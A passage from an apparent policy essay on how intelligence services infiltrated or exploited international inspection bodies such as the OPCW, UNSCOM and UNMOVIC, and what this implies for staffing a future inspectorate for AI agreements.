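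A national service, not the court, caught Cherkasov. Dutch officials turned him away because of information from the FBI, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Washington indicts Russian spy posing himself as Brazilian citizen* (2023). The only public evidence that he passed the court's checks is his own message, and he may have exaggerated to please his superiors, but the court had certainly offered him the place. An inspectorate that screened candidates without help from national services could easily make the same mistake. A host state that refused all Russian inspectors wouldn't have stopped him either, because he was posing as a Brazilian.

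The Russian government admits that Cherkasov is a Russian citizen but denies that he is an intelligence officer, and says it wants him for heroin smuggling. A Brazilian court convicted him of fraud in 2022 and sentenced him to 15 years. His sentence is now five years for using forged documents, according to Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026), and the Brazilian authorities failed to prove at trial that he had spied in Brazil. A Brazilian judge has ordered his deportation, according to Eckel's *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent*. In December 2026, Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moscow was offering to exchange a jailed Brazilian beach footballer for him. Such an offer would be unusual for an ordinary smuggler, so Russia's interest in him fits the Dutch and American account better than its own.

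### What Western services did

The 1985 study contrasts Soviet employees with Western ones, whom it describes as career civil servants. But the CIA also had an agent on the UN staff. It recruited Shevchenko, one of the UN's most senior officials, and persuaded him to stay there as its agent before he defected. The Cipher Brief treats this as an act of bravery, and it may have been one, but the oath forbids UN officials from secretly working for a government.

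Apart from the UN inspections in Iraq, the closest Western parallel to a placed inspector comes from Kosovo. In 1998 and 1999, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) coordinated international monitors to check a ceasefire between Yugoslav forces and the Kosovo Liberation Army, an ethnic Albanian guerrilla group. *CIA Aided Kosovo Guerrilla Army* (Walker and Laverty, 2000) cites admissions by American intelligence agents that CIA officers were among the monitors. The officers reportedly built ties with the guerrillas and gave them American training manuals and advice on fighting the Yugoslav army and Serbian police. Some European diplomats complained that this had undermined efforts to reach a political settlement.

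These monitors used their position to help one of the two sides they were supposed to be observing, which is worse for a verification body than collecting secrets. After Kosovo, host states have reason to worry about American inspectors as well as Russian or Chinese ones.

Western services also eavesdropped on international officials from outside their organisations. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the Bush administration had intercepted dozens of calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats. Officials were looking for evidence to force him out, according to the Arms Control Association's *ElBaradei Unopposed for Third Term*. It was the third such report in two years, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Found Spying on Head Of UN Atomic Watchdog* (2004), after reports of American eavesdropping on diplomats before a Security Council vote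 on Iraq and British eavesdropping on Secretary-General Kofi Annan. An IAEA spokesman said, "We've always assumed that this kind of thing goes on", as quoted in The Week's *U.S. spied on IAEA*.

### The attempt to hack the OPCW from a car park

In April 2018, Russian intelligence tried to get into the computers of an inspection body, the OPCW, without an insider. Four GRU officers travelled to The Hague on diplomatic passports and parked a rental car next to the OPCW's headquarters. The boot held equipment for breaking into the organisation's Wi-Fi. Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April, with help from its civilian counterpart and British agencies, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*.

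Around that time, the OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent from the Salisbury poisoning, which Britain blamed on the GRU. It was also due to analyse a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, according to the UK government's *Minister for Europe statement*. The four men planned to go on to a Swiss laboratory that was doing analysis for the OPCW. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said they had been on a "routine visit", according to DutchNews.nl (2018). US prosecutors later indicted all four, but no court has tested the charges.

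The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* summarises the indictment's account of how the unit chose its methods. Its hackers first worked from Russia, using fake websites and deceptive emails. If they failed to obtain passwords, or if the accounts they broke into lacked the right access, a team flew out to attack the network from nearby. Sending a team took far less time than building a false identity. The whole team was also much easier to replace than a man with a twelve-year cover story, and its members' diplomatic passports helped to keep them out of prison.

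A hacker can't do everything an insider can. Access to the OPCW's Wi-Fi might have exposed draft findings, laboratory results and travel plans, but it wouldn't have let the GRU stand in a chemical plant, question an engineer or change how an inspector interpreted a sample. To get information stored on an AI inspectorate's network, a hostile service would probably try hacking first and use an insider if that failed. An insider can also help hackers, and the AIVD warned that Cherkasov could have arranged access to the court's digital systems.

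Intelligence services can gain access through honest inspectors without the inspectors knowing. In 2016, according to the same indictment, GRU officers broke into the Wi-Fi of a hotel in Lausanne that was hosting an anti-doping conference. They took over the laptop of a Canadian official staying there, and their colleagues used the stolen credentials to break into the network of the official's organisation in Canada. AI inspectors would spend many nights in hotels, often in the country they were inspecting.

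### Who is missing from the record

These cases involve people who were caught, or at least accused. A successful placement leaves no court file, and even failures often stay secret. In the 1980s, about ten spies a year quietly left the United States after the FBI asked the State Department to expel them, according to U.S. News & World Report, and most cases at the UN never made the news. The public record therefore probably understates the number of spies and overrepresents careless ones.

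Counts of alleged Soviet agents may include some people who did nothing wrong. In the late 1970s, Time's *KGB* named a Soviet employee in the IAEA's data-processing section as a KGB agent, with no published proof beyond the word of European intelligence experts. Readers can't tell whether the accusation was true. Accounts of Soviet hiring methods are more credible than these counts, because many of the methods relied on UN rules that anyone could look up.

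The number of known cases from each country is also an unreliable guide to how often its services placed people in international organisations. Soviet defectors told their stories to Western governments, which had good reason to publicise them. The Cipher Brief concludes that Western services "surely" used the UN in the same way, but concedes that documents are hard to find. None of the cases here involves Chinese intelligence, although China would be a main party to most of the proposed AI agreements. Little can be inferred from this about what Chinese services have done, and an inspectorate would have to plan for them largely from Russian and American cases.

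## What did intelligence services do inside UNSCOM?

The best-documented case of Western services working through an inspectorate comes from Iraq. In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq's army out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to disarm the country. Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UNSCOM had to find and destroy these weapons, and it also helped the IAEA deal with the nuclear weapons programme. Iraq could resume oil exports once it had complied. Weiner (1999), in *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*, counts more than 7,000 inspectors over seven years and calls UNSCOM the first international intelligence service.

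Rolf Ekeus, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNSCOM until July 1997, when the Australian diplomat Richard Butler took over. Charles Duelfer, an American, was the deputy. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, joined in 1991, led some of its most confrontational inspections and resigned in August 1998. Much of what outsiders know about the spying comes from Ritter and from unnamed officials who spoke to American newspapers in early 1999. Most of these people had a reputation or a policy to defend.

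### Why UNSCOM needed intelligence

Ekeus expected a quick technical job, because the oil ban was costing Iraq about $30 million a day. Within a month or two, it became clear that Iraq was lying about its weapons, he recalled in *Yale-UN Oral History* (2000). In June 1991, inspectors at a military site climbed a water tower and saw lorries leaving by the back gate. They gave chase, and Iraqi guards fired shots. The inspectors still photographed the cargo, which was giant magnets for enriching uranium, according to Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999).

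UNSCOM could not search a whole country for hidden lorries by itself. It had no satellites or spy planes, and most people who could read aerial photographs worked for intelligence agencies. It also had no regular UN budget. According to *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* (Crossette, 1999), UNSCOM relied on donations for its first years, especially from Washington, and governments lent it most of its experts.

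In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how much Iraq was still hiding. He had commanded the Special Security Organization, which both hid the weapons programmes and guarded the president. Its concealment and bodyguard units used the same encrypted radio frequencies, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. Anyone who listened in to find weapons would also learn how Iraq protected Saddam. Ekeus said he warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. An AI inspectorate could face the same problem at a data centre that trains civilian and military models on the same chips.

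Newspapers in 1999 often ran four activities together, although UNSCOM had agreed to some of them and apparently knew nothing of others.

| Activity | Did UNSCOM's leaders know? | Who confirmed it | Who denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments gave UNSCOM photographs, tips and technical help | Yes, and the Security Council had called for it | UNSCOM, the UN and the United States | Nobody |
| Inspectors recorded Iraqi security radio, and Washington kept part of the results | They requested the recordings but could not check what Washington kept | US officials, in January 1999 | Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anybody |
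| American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays | Ekeus and Butler said they did not | Unnamed US officials only | The White House would not comment directly |
| Intelligence officers served on inspection teams | Ekeus knew about some, according to Ritter | US and UN officials, in general terms | US officials denied that Americans reported home outside UNSCOM's channels |

### Intelligence that governments gave lawfully

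The most valuable help came from a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane. The United States lent it to UNSCOM with a pilot who was formally under UNSCOM's command, so that Iraq would have no grounds to treat him as a spy if it shot him down. About two days before a flight, Ekeus's office told Iraq where the plane would enter and leave and gave a 14-hour window, but kept the route secret. Analysts studied the pictures for oddities such as a new ventilation system on a factory roof. UNSCOM then inspected the suspicious sites more closely by helicopter and found that about 90% were innocent.

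In an interview with Scoblic (1999), *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, Butler said that about 40 states had helped, including Russia and France. UNSCOM also shared some information with governments, with the chairman's approval. For example, a government that wanted to help UNSCOM's analysts could ask for an inspection report, and UNSCOM would delete sensitive details, such as the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq, before sharing it.

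Ritter found the CIA's analysis of the U-2 photographs inadequate, so he took the film to Israel. Ekeus authorised this, and the US government approved each request in writing, according to Ritter's interview in Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*. Israeli analysts could identify, for instance, who worked in a particular building. In return, Israel saw American photographs of Iraq, which had fired missiles at it in 1991. Ritter believed that UNSCOM would have run out of leads by the end of 1995 without Israeli help.

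All of this was probably within the rules. The United Nations' *Press Briefing* (1999) records that when a reporter asked whether Ritter's regular meetings with Israeli and American intelligence agents had compromised UNSCOM's neutrality, the UN spokesman said no, because the Security Council had called on all states to assist. But the help was still politically damaging. Few things could have made UNSCOM look worse in the Arab world than a secret partnership with Israel, and Ritter and the Israelis both insisted on keeping it quiet.

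### The radio interception UNSCOM asked for

In 1995, Ritter proposed that Israeli intelligence lend UNSCOM commercial radio scanners and recorders. Ekeus approved the plan, and from early 1996 inspectors carried the equipment around Iraq, at first in backpacks, according to Time. They picked up orders to hide material and warnings to weapons sites that inspectors were coming. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States had to decode and translate the recordings, which took too long to help on the day of an inspection, but the recordings did show UNSCOM how the hiding worked. British analysts found about 99% of the conversations useless and grew tired of going through them.

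UNSCOM struggled almost from the start to get back the data it collected. In September 1996, Ekeus gave the CIA's director, John Deutch, a memo complaining that UNSCOM had run three collection missions since January and had been denied the data from all of them, according to Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*.

In March 1998, the United States took over the operation. At least one American military intelligence operative entered Iraq as a member of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic receivers. These tracked only the frequencies that interested the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping service, and sent the signals by satellite to NSA headquarters in Maryland. The Israelis had given UNSCOM complete transcripts, but the NSA supplied partial ones, and Washington allowed only Butler and Duelfer to see them. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans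 arranged for them to visit the NSA and inspect the raw material.

The reason for the takeover is disputed. American officials said Ekeus and Butler feared for inspectors' lives if the Iraqis found the portable scanners. Ritter said Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out so that it alone would control the results. Both could be true, because a fixed receiver would make the inspectors safer and give whoever ran it more control.

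Ritter also said that the United States had stopped passing anything back to UNSCOM (Lynch, 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). He was poorly placed to know, because Washington had cut off his access. American officials attributed this to his marriage to a Russian and an investigation into whether he had improperly given Israel classified information. They insisted that UNSCOM still received everything relevant to its work. Butler told Lynch it was "completely false" that he had handed the operation to the Americans. His denial is hard to reconcile with the American account, in which the NSA ran the system and Butler received its transcripts, unless he meant only that he had never approved its use for other purposes.

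The Clinton administration changed its public position within days. When the Washington Post and the Boston Globe published the first reports on 6 January 1999, the White House declined to comment on intelligence matters. Later that day, officials conceded that the United States had received information through the inspectors but called it a by-product of their mission, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). By 8 January, officials had confirmed the radio interception. The United States had kept information it considered irrelevant to UNSCOM, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, though officials said this had proved to be of little value.

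UNSCOM had a good reason to record these conversations, and the Security Council had given it broad powers. UNSCOM's mistake was letting a member state choose the frequencies, decode the recordings and decide what to hand over. After March 1998, nobody at UNSCOM could independently tell whether the system was being used for disarmament or for something else.

### The antennas hidden in the camera relays

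UNSCOM had placed video cameras in Iraqi weapons factories, and at first staff had to drive to each site to change the tapes and batteries. In 1996, the United States offered to build radio relays to send the pictures straight to UNSCOM's office in Baghdad. On 2 March 1999, the Washington Post reported that the technicians who installed the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas inside to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The Post also reported that at least two other technicians, lent by the US government to run the camera system, worked for the CIA, according to the summary in CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

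The antenna operation is the clearest example of piggybacking in the affair. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, points out two differences from the radio interception. The Americans reportedly hid the antennas without UNSCOM's knowledge, and they wanted information about Iraq's ordinary armed forces, which had nothing to do with banned weapons.

The evidence is good but incomplete. The Post cited documents and unnamed but knowledgeable American officials. A White House spokesman replied that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but he would not say whether UNSCOM had known about the operation. Ekeus, Butler and Secretary-General Kofi Annan all said they had not known. After leaving office, Butler told Scoblic that others had "credibly argued" that an extra circuit might have been added to some of the equipment, but that he could not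 know what he did not know. Ekeus told Frontline in April 1999 that the operation had been "a fatal lack of judgment". A year later, he was less sure that it had happened, and said that if it had, it was "stupid beyond belief". He associated the reports more with Butler's time in charge than with his own, although the antennas were reportedly installed during his.

Ritter would neither confirm nor deny the story, but he described a similar discovery to Frontline. He once noticed activity under UNSCOM's cover that looked to him like American intelligence collection, and he doubted that Ekeus had approved it. He said that when he raised it with Duelfer, Duelfer advised him to "stop digging" or risk trouble with the FBI. Ritter gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memo and dropped the matter. He did not tell Ekeus, because he considered himself an American first, and he later wondered whether that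 had been cowardly.

Only Ritter's side of this conversation is public. If he reported it accurately, two senior UN officials suspected or knew that their own government was misusing the inspections, and neither told the chairman. They could have done this without being American agents. Ritter had fought Washington for years over UNSCOM's independence, and he still would not expose an American operation to his Swedish boss.

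### Intelligence officers on the inspection teams

Ritter's book *Endgame* contains the most detailed account of intelligence officers among the inspectors. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) drew on advance proofs of it. According to Ritter, a CIA official he calls Moe Dobbs helped him plan large inspections from the spring of 1992, and Dobbs's men drove vehicles, organised supplies and ran communications. Ritter said that Ekeus knew who employed Dobbs, though they never discussed it.

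American officials acknowledged that the CIA had provided specialists for the teams. Other officials told the Post that several countries had assigned intelligence agents to UNSCOM. Russia sent a senior KGB officer, according to Time. Duelfer defended the practice to Crossette. He said that when UNSCOM asked a country for three linguists, it did not care where they came from, and that the Red Cross had no chemical weapons experts to lend.

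Ritter saw nothing wrong with having a CIA employee on a team as long as that person took orders only from Ekeus. Every inspector had signed a contract with Ekeus not to take instructions from any government or tell one about the work. But Ritter conceded that a CIA employee would do what Washington asked if US policy changed. The US Defense Department paid Ritter's own salary and considered him on loan. Shenon reports that the department later demanded to review his book before publication, citing his contract.

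According to Ritter, nine CIA paramilitary officers were on an inspection team that tried to enter sites of the Special Republican Guard, one of the units protecting Saddam, in June 1996. Iraqi dissidents attempted a coup that month, and some of the plotters came from units the team wanted to inspect. Ritter suspected that the CIA had coordinated the timing of the inspection and the coup, but he admitted he had no direct evidence. The timing may have been a coincidence, since UNSCOM had its own reasons to inspect the guards who hid the weapons.

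According to Ritter, the Iraqis had penetrated the plot months earlier, and one of them told him that the inspectors were being used to support it. Even if the CIA officers only drove cars and fixed radios, Iraq had good reason to suspect them of doing more. An inspectorate can hardly persuade its host that intelligence officers are harmless when they come from a government trying to overthrow that host.

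### Leaks to other governments

American spying received nearly all the attention, but Butler told Scoblic that members of his staff from other countries were also passing assessments, reports and information to the governments that had sent them. He called this "a low level of malfeasance" and refused to name anyone. He also accused Russia of feigning distress over American spying, since he had no doubt that the officials it lent to UNSCOM fully briefed Moscow.

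Butler had an obvious reason to shift attention away from Washington, but there is other evidence of leaks. Commission officials told Crossette that somebody, apparently Russians, had warned Iraq ahead of early inspections until UNSCOM found the leaks and changed its procedures. Ekeus also recalled concerns that warnings were reaching Iraq, so he told only a few people the next target. He thought most of his staff kept to their contracts, though some may have talked a little about their experiences.

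These leaks may have damaged the search for weapons more than the American eavesdropping did. A warning gave Iraq time to empty the building, whereas a hidden antenna collected military secrets without necessarily disrupting an inspection. But Iraq also learned of inspections by bugging the inspectors and following their cars, so an empty building did not prove that anyone on the team had leaked the plans.

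### How each side defended itself

In its defence, the Clinton administration cited UN resolutions that called on states to assist UNSCOM. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the administration blamed Iraq for having the same units guard both the weapons and the president. One American intelligence official asked Time whether the listeners were "supposed to put our fingers in our ears" when they heard something interesting. This is a fair defence of overhearing things by accident, but it does not explain why UNSCOM could not see all of its own recordings, and it does not justify the antennas.

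Some American denials were also narrower than they sounded. The State Department's spokesman said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with UNSCOM staff to gather intelligence for the purpose of weakening Saddam's government. That left open whether information collected for another purpose was later used against the regime. A White House spokesman went further in March, saying that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had been used for regime change. He would not discuss the antennas, so it is unclear whether his denial covered what they had picked up.

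Butler said he had reduced UNSCOM's reliance on intelligence agencies. He told Scoblic that he continued most of what he inherited in 1997 but rejected some proposals in 1998 because they could have compromised UNSCOM's integrity or invited misrepresentation. He thought the idea that Washington had co-opted him was a joke, since he had once clashed with American officials over a nuclear test ban. His account is compatible with the takeover of the radio interception in March 1998, because UNSCOM could have run fewer intelligence operations and still lost control of the most important one.

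When Ritter resigned in August 1998, he complained that the United States was doing too little for UNSCOM, accusing it of blocking inspections and withholding intelligence. By the following January he was saying that it had taken over the eavesdropping for itself. These complaints are more consistent than his critics allowed, because both were about UNSCOM losing control over its own work. He did not object to CIA planners or intercepted radio messages as long as Ekeus was in charge. Butler accused him of claiming to have been at meetings he never attended, and Shenon notes that the book does not document all of its conclusions. His general account of the radio interception still holds up well because American officials confirmed most of it, but his suspicions about the coup have no such support.

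Annan's office gave two incompatible accounts. Advisers who would not be named told Gellman that Annan had convincing evidence of UNSCOM helping the United States to spy, and that the UN could not be party to overthrowing one of its members. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999) reports that, on the day the article appeared, Annan's spokesman said the office had no evidence, only rumours, and that the Security Council was responsible for overseeing UNSCOM. He also denied that Annan was pressing Butler to resign, although some of the advisers had told Gellman that he was. American officials believed the leak was a move against Butler. It may well have been, but two days later they confirmed much of what the advisers had said about the eavesdropping.

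For years Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying, and in late 1997 it expelled the Americans among them. It was right about some of the spying, and any government would object to inspectors who helped a foreign power track its leader. But Iraq also made absurd claims, including that the UN had planted germs to infect its people. The spying also doesn't explain why Iraq hid its weapons, since the hiding began in 1991 and, according to Ritter, the first CIA officers joined the teams later.

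### Did the material guide the December 1998 air strikes?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq from 16 to 19 December 1998 in Operation Desert Fox. The official aim was to weaken Iraq's ability to produce banned weapons and threaten its neighbours. *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (Arkin, 1999) draws on the target list and on correspondence with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. Of the 100 targets, 49 belonged to the regime, including palaces, secret police offices and the barracks of Saddam's guards. Another 35 were air defences, and three were Republican Guard bases. Only 13 were related to chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles.

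Arkin wrote that the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them. Ritter believed this too. He had seen a military photograph of a barracks in Tikrit where bombs had struck the sleeping quarters of the commander and of Saddam's bodyguards. He told Frontline that nobody had known about the place until his team found it.

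Butler strongly doubted that the Pentagon would depend on any single source for its targets, given everything else it had. American officials told Time that the listening devices had recorded details useful for choosing targets but helped only moderately. Arkin was not entirely detached either. According to a statement by Arkin that a reader quoted under emptywheel's *They've Been Lying since 1991* (2005), Annan's office hired him in 1998 to look into the spying allegations. If the quotation is accurate, it also suggests that Annan's office took the "rumours" rather seriously.

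The planners probably used some of what UNSCOM had learned. Inspectors had spent years mapping the same guard units that the bombs hit, and American officials admitted that the intercepts were somewhat useful. It is impossible to tell from the public evidence how much difference this made, because satellites and defectors could have supplied many of the same details.

Arkin's claim mostly concerns ordinary inspection records, which UNSCOM compiled for its own purposes. If UNSCOM shared these records with Washington in return for help, the Pentagon wouldn't have needed a hidden antenna or a disloyal inspector to get them. A ban on spying would therefore not have been enough to keep them out of the bombing plans. UNSCOM would also have needed a rule on what governments could do with the information it gave them, and some way to enforce that rule against its most powerful supporter.

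### Did the affair end UNSCOM?

The inspections had stopped before the first detailed reports of the eavesdropping appeared in January 1999. Iraq banned inspections on 5 August 1998 and routine monitoring on 31 October. In November it let the inspectors return but obstructed them again. Butler reported this to the Council and withdrew his staff just before the December bombing. Some newspapers later wrote that Iraq had expelled the inspectors at this point, an error that FAIR, an American media watchdog, has criticised. After the bombing, Iraq refused to let UNSCOM return. The reports of eavesdropping can therefore only have affected UNSCOM's chances of returning.

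Those chances were already poor. Within about a year of the Gulf War, Russia, France and China had begun calling for looser sanctions. All three wanted business with Iraq, which owed Russia billions of dollars for weapons. American policy also gave Iraq less reason to cooperate. Ritter understood a March 1997 speech by Secretary of State Madeleine Albright to mean that sanctions would stay whatever Iraq did about its weapons. If he was right, Iraq could no longer expect to regain its oil exports by disarming.

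Ekeus concluded that UNSCOM "broke down because of political reasons", and Butler said that it had lost the support of the Security Council. David Kay, who had led the first nuclear inspections, put the main blame on Iraq. Ritter disagreed, arguing that Iraq had behaved the same way for eight years and UNSCOM had survived seven of them, so something else must have ended it. He blamed Washington and Butler's closeness to it. His argument shows that Iraqi obstruction wasn't enough on its own to end UNSCOM, but not that American interference was the missing cause. The Council, which UNSCOM depended on to make Iraq give inspectors access, had also become more divided over those years.

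The affair made UNSCOM much harder to defend. A Russian ambassador said the January reports justified Moscow's distrust of Butler, but Russia had wanted him gone long before, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Slams UNSCOM Chief*. In February, Butler announced that he would not seek another term. In March, a UN panel recommended that inspections continue and, if anything, become more intrusive. It also recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible. The panel could be expected to support inspections, since 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

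In December 1999, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Russia opposed giving UNSCOM's staff any role in the new body and objected to Ekeus as its head. Ekeus's close knowledge of Iraqi weapons seems to have counted against him at least as much as any association with spying.

UNSCOM would probably have ended even without the spying scandal, because Iraq had shut it out and three of the Council's five permanent members no longer wanted to force it back in. The scandal probably sped up its end and gave its opponents a respectable, partly true argument. Even a scrupulously independent UNSCOM might not have held the Council together, because the disputes over trade, sanctions and American power would have remained.

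UN weapons searches did not resume until November 2002. In 1999, Butler was certain that Iraq was using the inspectors' absence to make new chemical and biological weapons. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a search team that Duelfer later led found no significant stockpiles of either.

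## Who should employ the inspectors?

The UN panel that reviewed the Iraq inspections wanted inspectors to be UN employees, whereas UNSCOM had mostly used government employees on secondment. An AI inspectorate would have to choose between these two arrangements, unless the treaty states inspected each other directly with their own officials.

Whoever employs the inspectors controls their pay and careers, and therefore much of what they stand to gain or lose by being disloyal.

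| Arrangement | Whom the inspector answers to | Who pays | Who can dismiss | What a disloyal inspector gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | The inspectorate, and in practice often the lending government too | Usually the lending government | The inspectorate can send the person home, and the government can recall them | Favour with the employer they will return to, at little risk to their salary |
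| Direct employment | The inspectorate | The inspectorate | The inspectorate | Whatever an intelligence service secretly offers, at the risk of losing the job |
| Party-on-party inspection | Their own government | Their own government | Their own government | Nothing extra for reporting home, which is the job, but the host might pay them to overlook a violation |

### Inspectors on loan from governments

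Governments lent and paid almost everyone at UNSCOM's headquarters and on its inspection teams, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, comparing the two bodies. Ewen Buchanan, who worked for both, described how this happened in a Yale-UN Oral History interview (2001). In 1995, UNSCOM asked the British Foreign Office to find someone for a vacant post. Buchanan had already left the Foreign Office, but a colleague there offered him the job and said it would pay him. The UN paid only support staff, such as secretaries and travel clerks. An inspector from the British army stayed on the army's payroll and received about $100 a day from the UN for hotels and other local costs.

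UNSCOM initially borrowed inspectors because it had no regular budget, only donations and frozen Iraqi assets that Washington had transferred to the UN. From 1996, it received 0.8% of the proceeds of Iraq's oil sales. This share roughly matched its cash costs of $15–16 million every six months, and once the Security Council let Iraq sell more oil, UNSCOM took in much more than it spent. A lack of money therefore doesn't explain why it kept borrowing inspectors.

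This may be partly because the borrowed inspectors were often very good. Few people anywhere had worked on producing chemical or biological weapons, and according to UNMOVIC's review, many countries at first offered their best experts. Later they tended to send less experienced people. UNSCOM also couldn't always get the same inspectors back for follow-up visits, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites and officials their predecessors already knew.

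Even without a bribe, inspectors on secondment have a reason to pass information to the ministry that lent them, because they will go back to working for it. If the inspectorate finds out and sends them home, they keep their salary and may be promoted. The ministry can also recall an inspector who tells it too little, even if the inspectorate values their work.

*Misunderestimated Arms Control* (Hatt 2001) recommends that the inspecting body pay its inspectors' salaries, so that they know whom they work for, and remove those who do not fit in, however their governments react. Hatt had been one of UNSCOM's commissioners, a group of experts and diplomats who advised its chairman. The commissioners did not formally represent their countries, but Hatt did the job from Britain's defence ministry, and UNMOVIC's review concedes that most commissioners echoed their country's political views. Putting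 inspectors on an international payroll would not change this if governments still supplied the advisers.

Hatt makes a partial exception for intelligence analysts, whom an inspectorate needs in order to judge tips from national agencies. He expects them to keep informal links with their old agencies even if the inspectorate pays them, and thinks these links can help the inspectorate get new information. He advises its leaders to take the analysts' national ties into account when weighing their advice. This is realistic, but analysts can also pass information back to their old agencies. An AI inspectorate would need similar analysts to assess tips about hidden data centres, and they would know which sites it suspected.

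### How the UN stopped accepting free staff

Governments also lent staff to the UN Secretariat for free, an arrangement the UN called "gratis personnel". In September 1997, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to phase most of these staff out. The UN's *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) counted 204 of them that November, including 130 in the peacekeeping department and 52 at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. By 28 February 1999, all but one had left, according to the UN's *Gratis Personnel, Management Irregularities Resulting In Losses to Organization* (1999). The one who remained was working on a trial at the Yugoslavia tribunal.

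The UN's phase-out ended most free loans of staff, but it did not apply to interns, some technical experts or anyone serving with UNSCOM. At the time, UNSCOM was the only UN body whose borrowed staff faced newspaper accusations of spying.

Countries seem to have objected to free staff mainly for reasons other than spying. China complained that they upset the geographical balance of the Secretariat, particularly in peacekeeping, according to the United Nations record of a budget committee meeting. In September 1998, the peacekeeping department had 100 free staff alongside 116 of its own professionals. Guyana, speaking for China and the developing countries of the Group of 77, objected that borrowed staff had worked on contracts, a task that the General Assembly had reserved for UN employees. Delegates also struggled to learn how many free staff there were. One complained that the Secretariat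 gave "different figures at different times", as quoted in the Group of 77's *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*. An inspectorate that does not know how many of its staff are on loan, or from which governments, is unlikely to notice when one government has put too many of them in sensitive jobs.

Free staff may also have fallen outside Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids "the staff" to take instructions from governments. The General Assembly decided in *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* that they were not UN staff members. UNSCOM closed this gap with the promise of independence in every inspector's contract. An AI inspectorate that accepted any staff on loan would need a similar contract, or a treaty clause that covered everyone who worked for it.

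The Assembly still allowed free staff in two situations. The UN could borrow people for a limited time if it lacked very specialised expertise, or if it had a new and urgent task and the Assembly had not yet decided how to fund it. A new AI inspectorate could probably claim both exceptions. If it copied the UN's rule, it could fill up with borrowed experts in its first years, when it would depend most on human inspectors.

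Another UN rule barred free staff from taking a UN job until six months after their loan ended. This would have obstructed the Soviet practice of using temporary posts as a way into permanent ones. The Secretary-General waived the rule for 17 people at the Yugoslavia tribunal without first asking the Assembly, and Japan's delegate found the justification unconvincing. The tribunal presumably wanted to keep people who already knew its cases. An inspectorate would face the same pressure whenever a borrowed expert was hard to replace.

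Governments kept seconding staff to the UN after the free loans ended. When the UN converted 48 free peacekeeping posts into paid ones, it set aside 18 of them for serving military and police officers on secondment. The UN now paid these officers, but they would still return to their own forces.

### What UNMOVIC did differently

UNMOVIC had almost three years to find and train its own people before inspections resumed in late 2002. It hired its headquarters staff on fixed-term UN contracts. For the inspection teams, it drew up a roster of specialists from more than 50 countries, trained each of them for several weeks, and put those it called up on short-term UN contracts. UNSCOM had trained only its chief inspectors, for three days before a mission, and the other inspectors had learned on the job.

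UNMOVIC also bought most of its equipment and set up its own laboratory for screening samples. This made it harder for a government to repeat what American technicians reportedly did with UNSCOM's camera relays, because no government supplied and installed the purchased equipment. A manufacturer could still have tampered with it before the sale. Governments also still lent a few unusual instruments, such as ground-penetrating radar, and a few specialists, including communications staff. UNMOVIC's review treats these loans as minor, but a communications technician has unusually good opportunities to collect or copy messages.

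Mail & Guardian's *Blix will try to keep spies out of his team* (2002) reported that the team had 270 staff from 44 countries shortly before the first inspectors left for Iraq. UNSCOM had drawn on about a third as many countries. The staff included 27 Americans, 25 French, 22 Russians and 13 Britons. These four nationalities made up just under a third of the team, and Iraq or others had suspected all four countries' intelligence services of working inside UNSCOM.

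Iraq's foreign minister asked Hans Blix, the Swedish former head of the IAEA who ran UNMOVIC, to guarantee that his team was free of spies. Blix replied that "we can never guarantee that we have not been infiltrated", but said he had taken steps to filter out spies and would immediately dismiss any he found. He also thought the Iraqis would not have believed a guarantee.

According to the same article, governments had provided about half the staff, and UNMOVIC had found the rest through advertisements. This is compatible with UNMOVIC's own statement that it hired the vast majority of its staff as UN employees, because a government can propose a candidate whom the UN then hires and pays. Moscow had got its citizens into the UN in much this way for decades.

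UNMOVIC also kept some of UNSCOM's experienced people. They made up about a quarter of UNMOVIC's staff, according to the newspaper, and perhaps a third of UNSCOM's old staff, according to UNMOVIC's own review. UNMOVIC could hardly have managed without them, but if an intelligence service had recruited any of them in the 1990s, the new contract would not have ended that relationship.

### What a UN contract leaves unchanged

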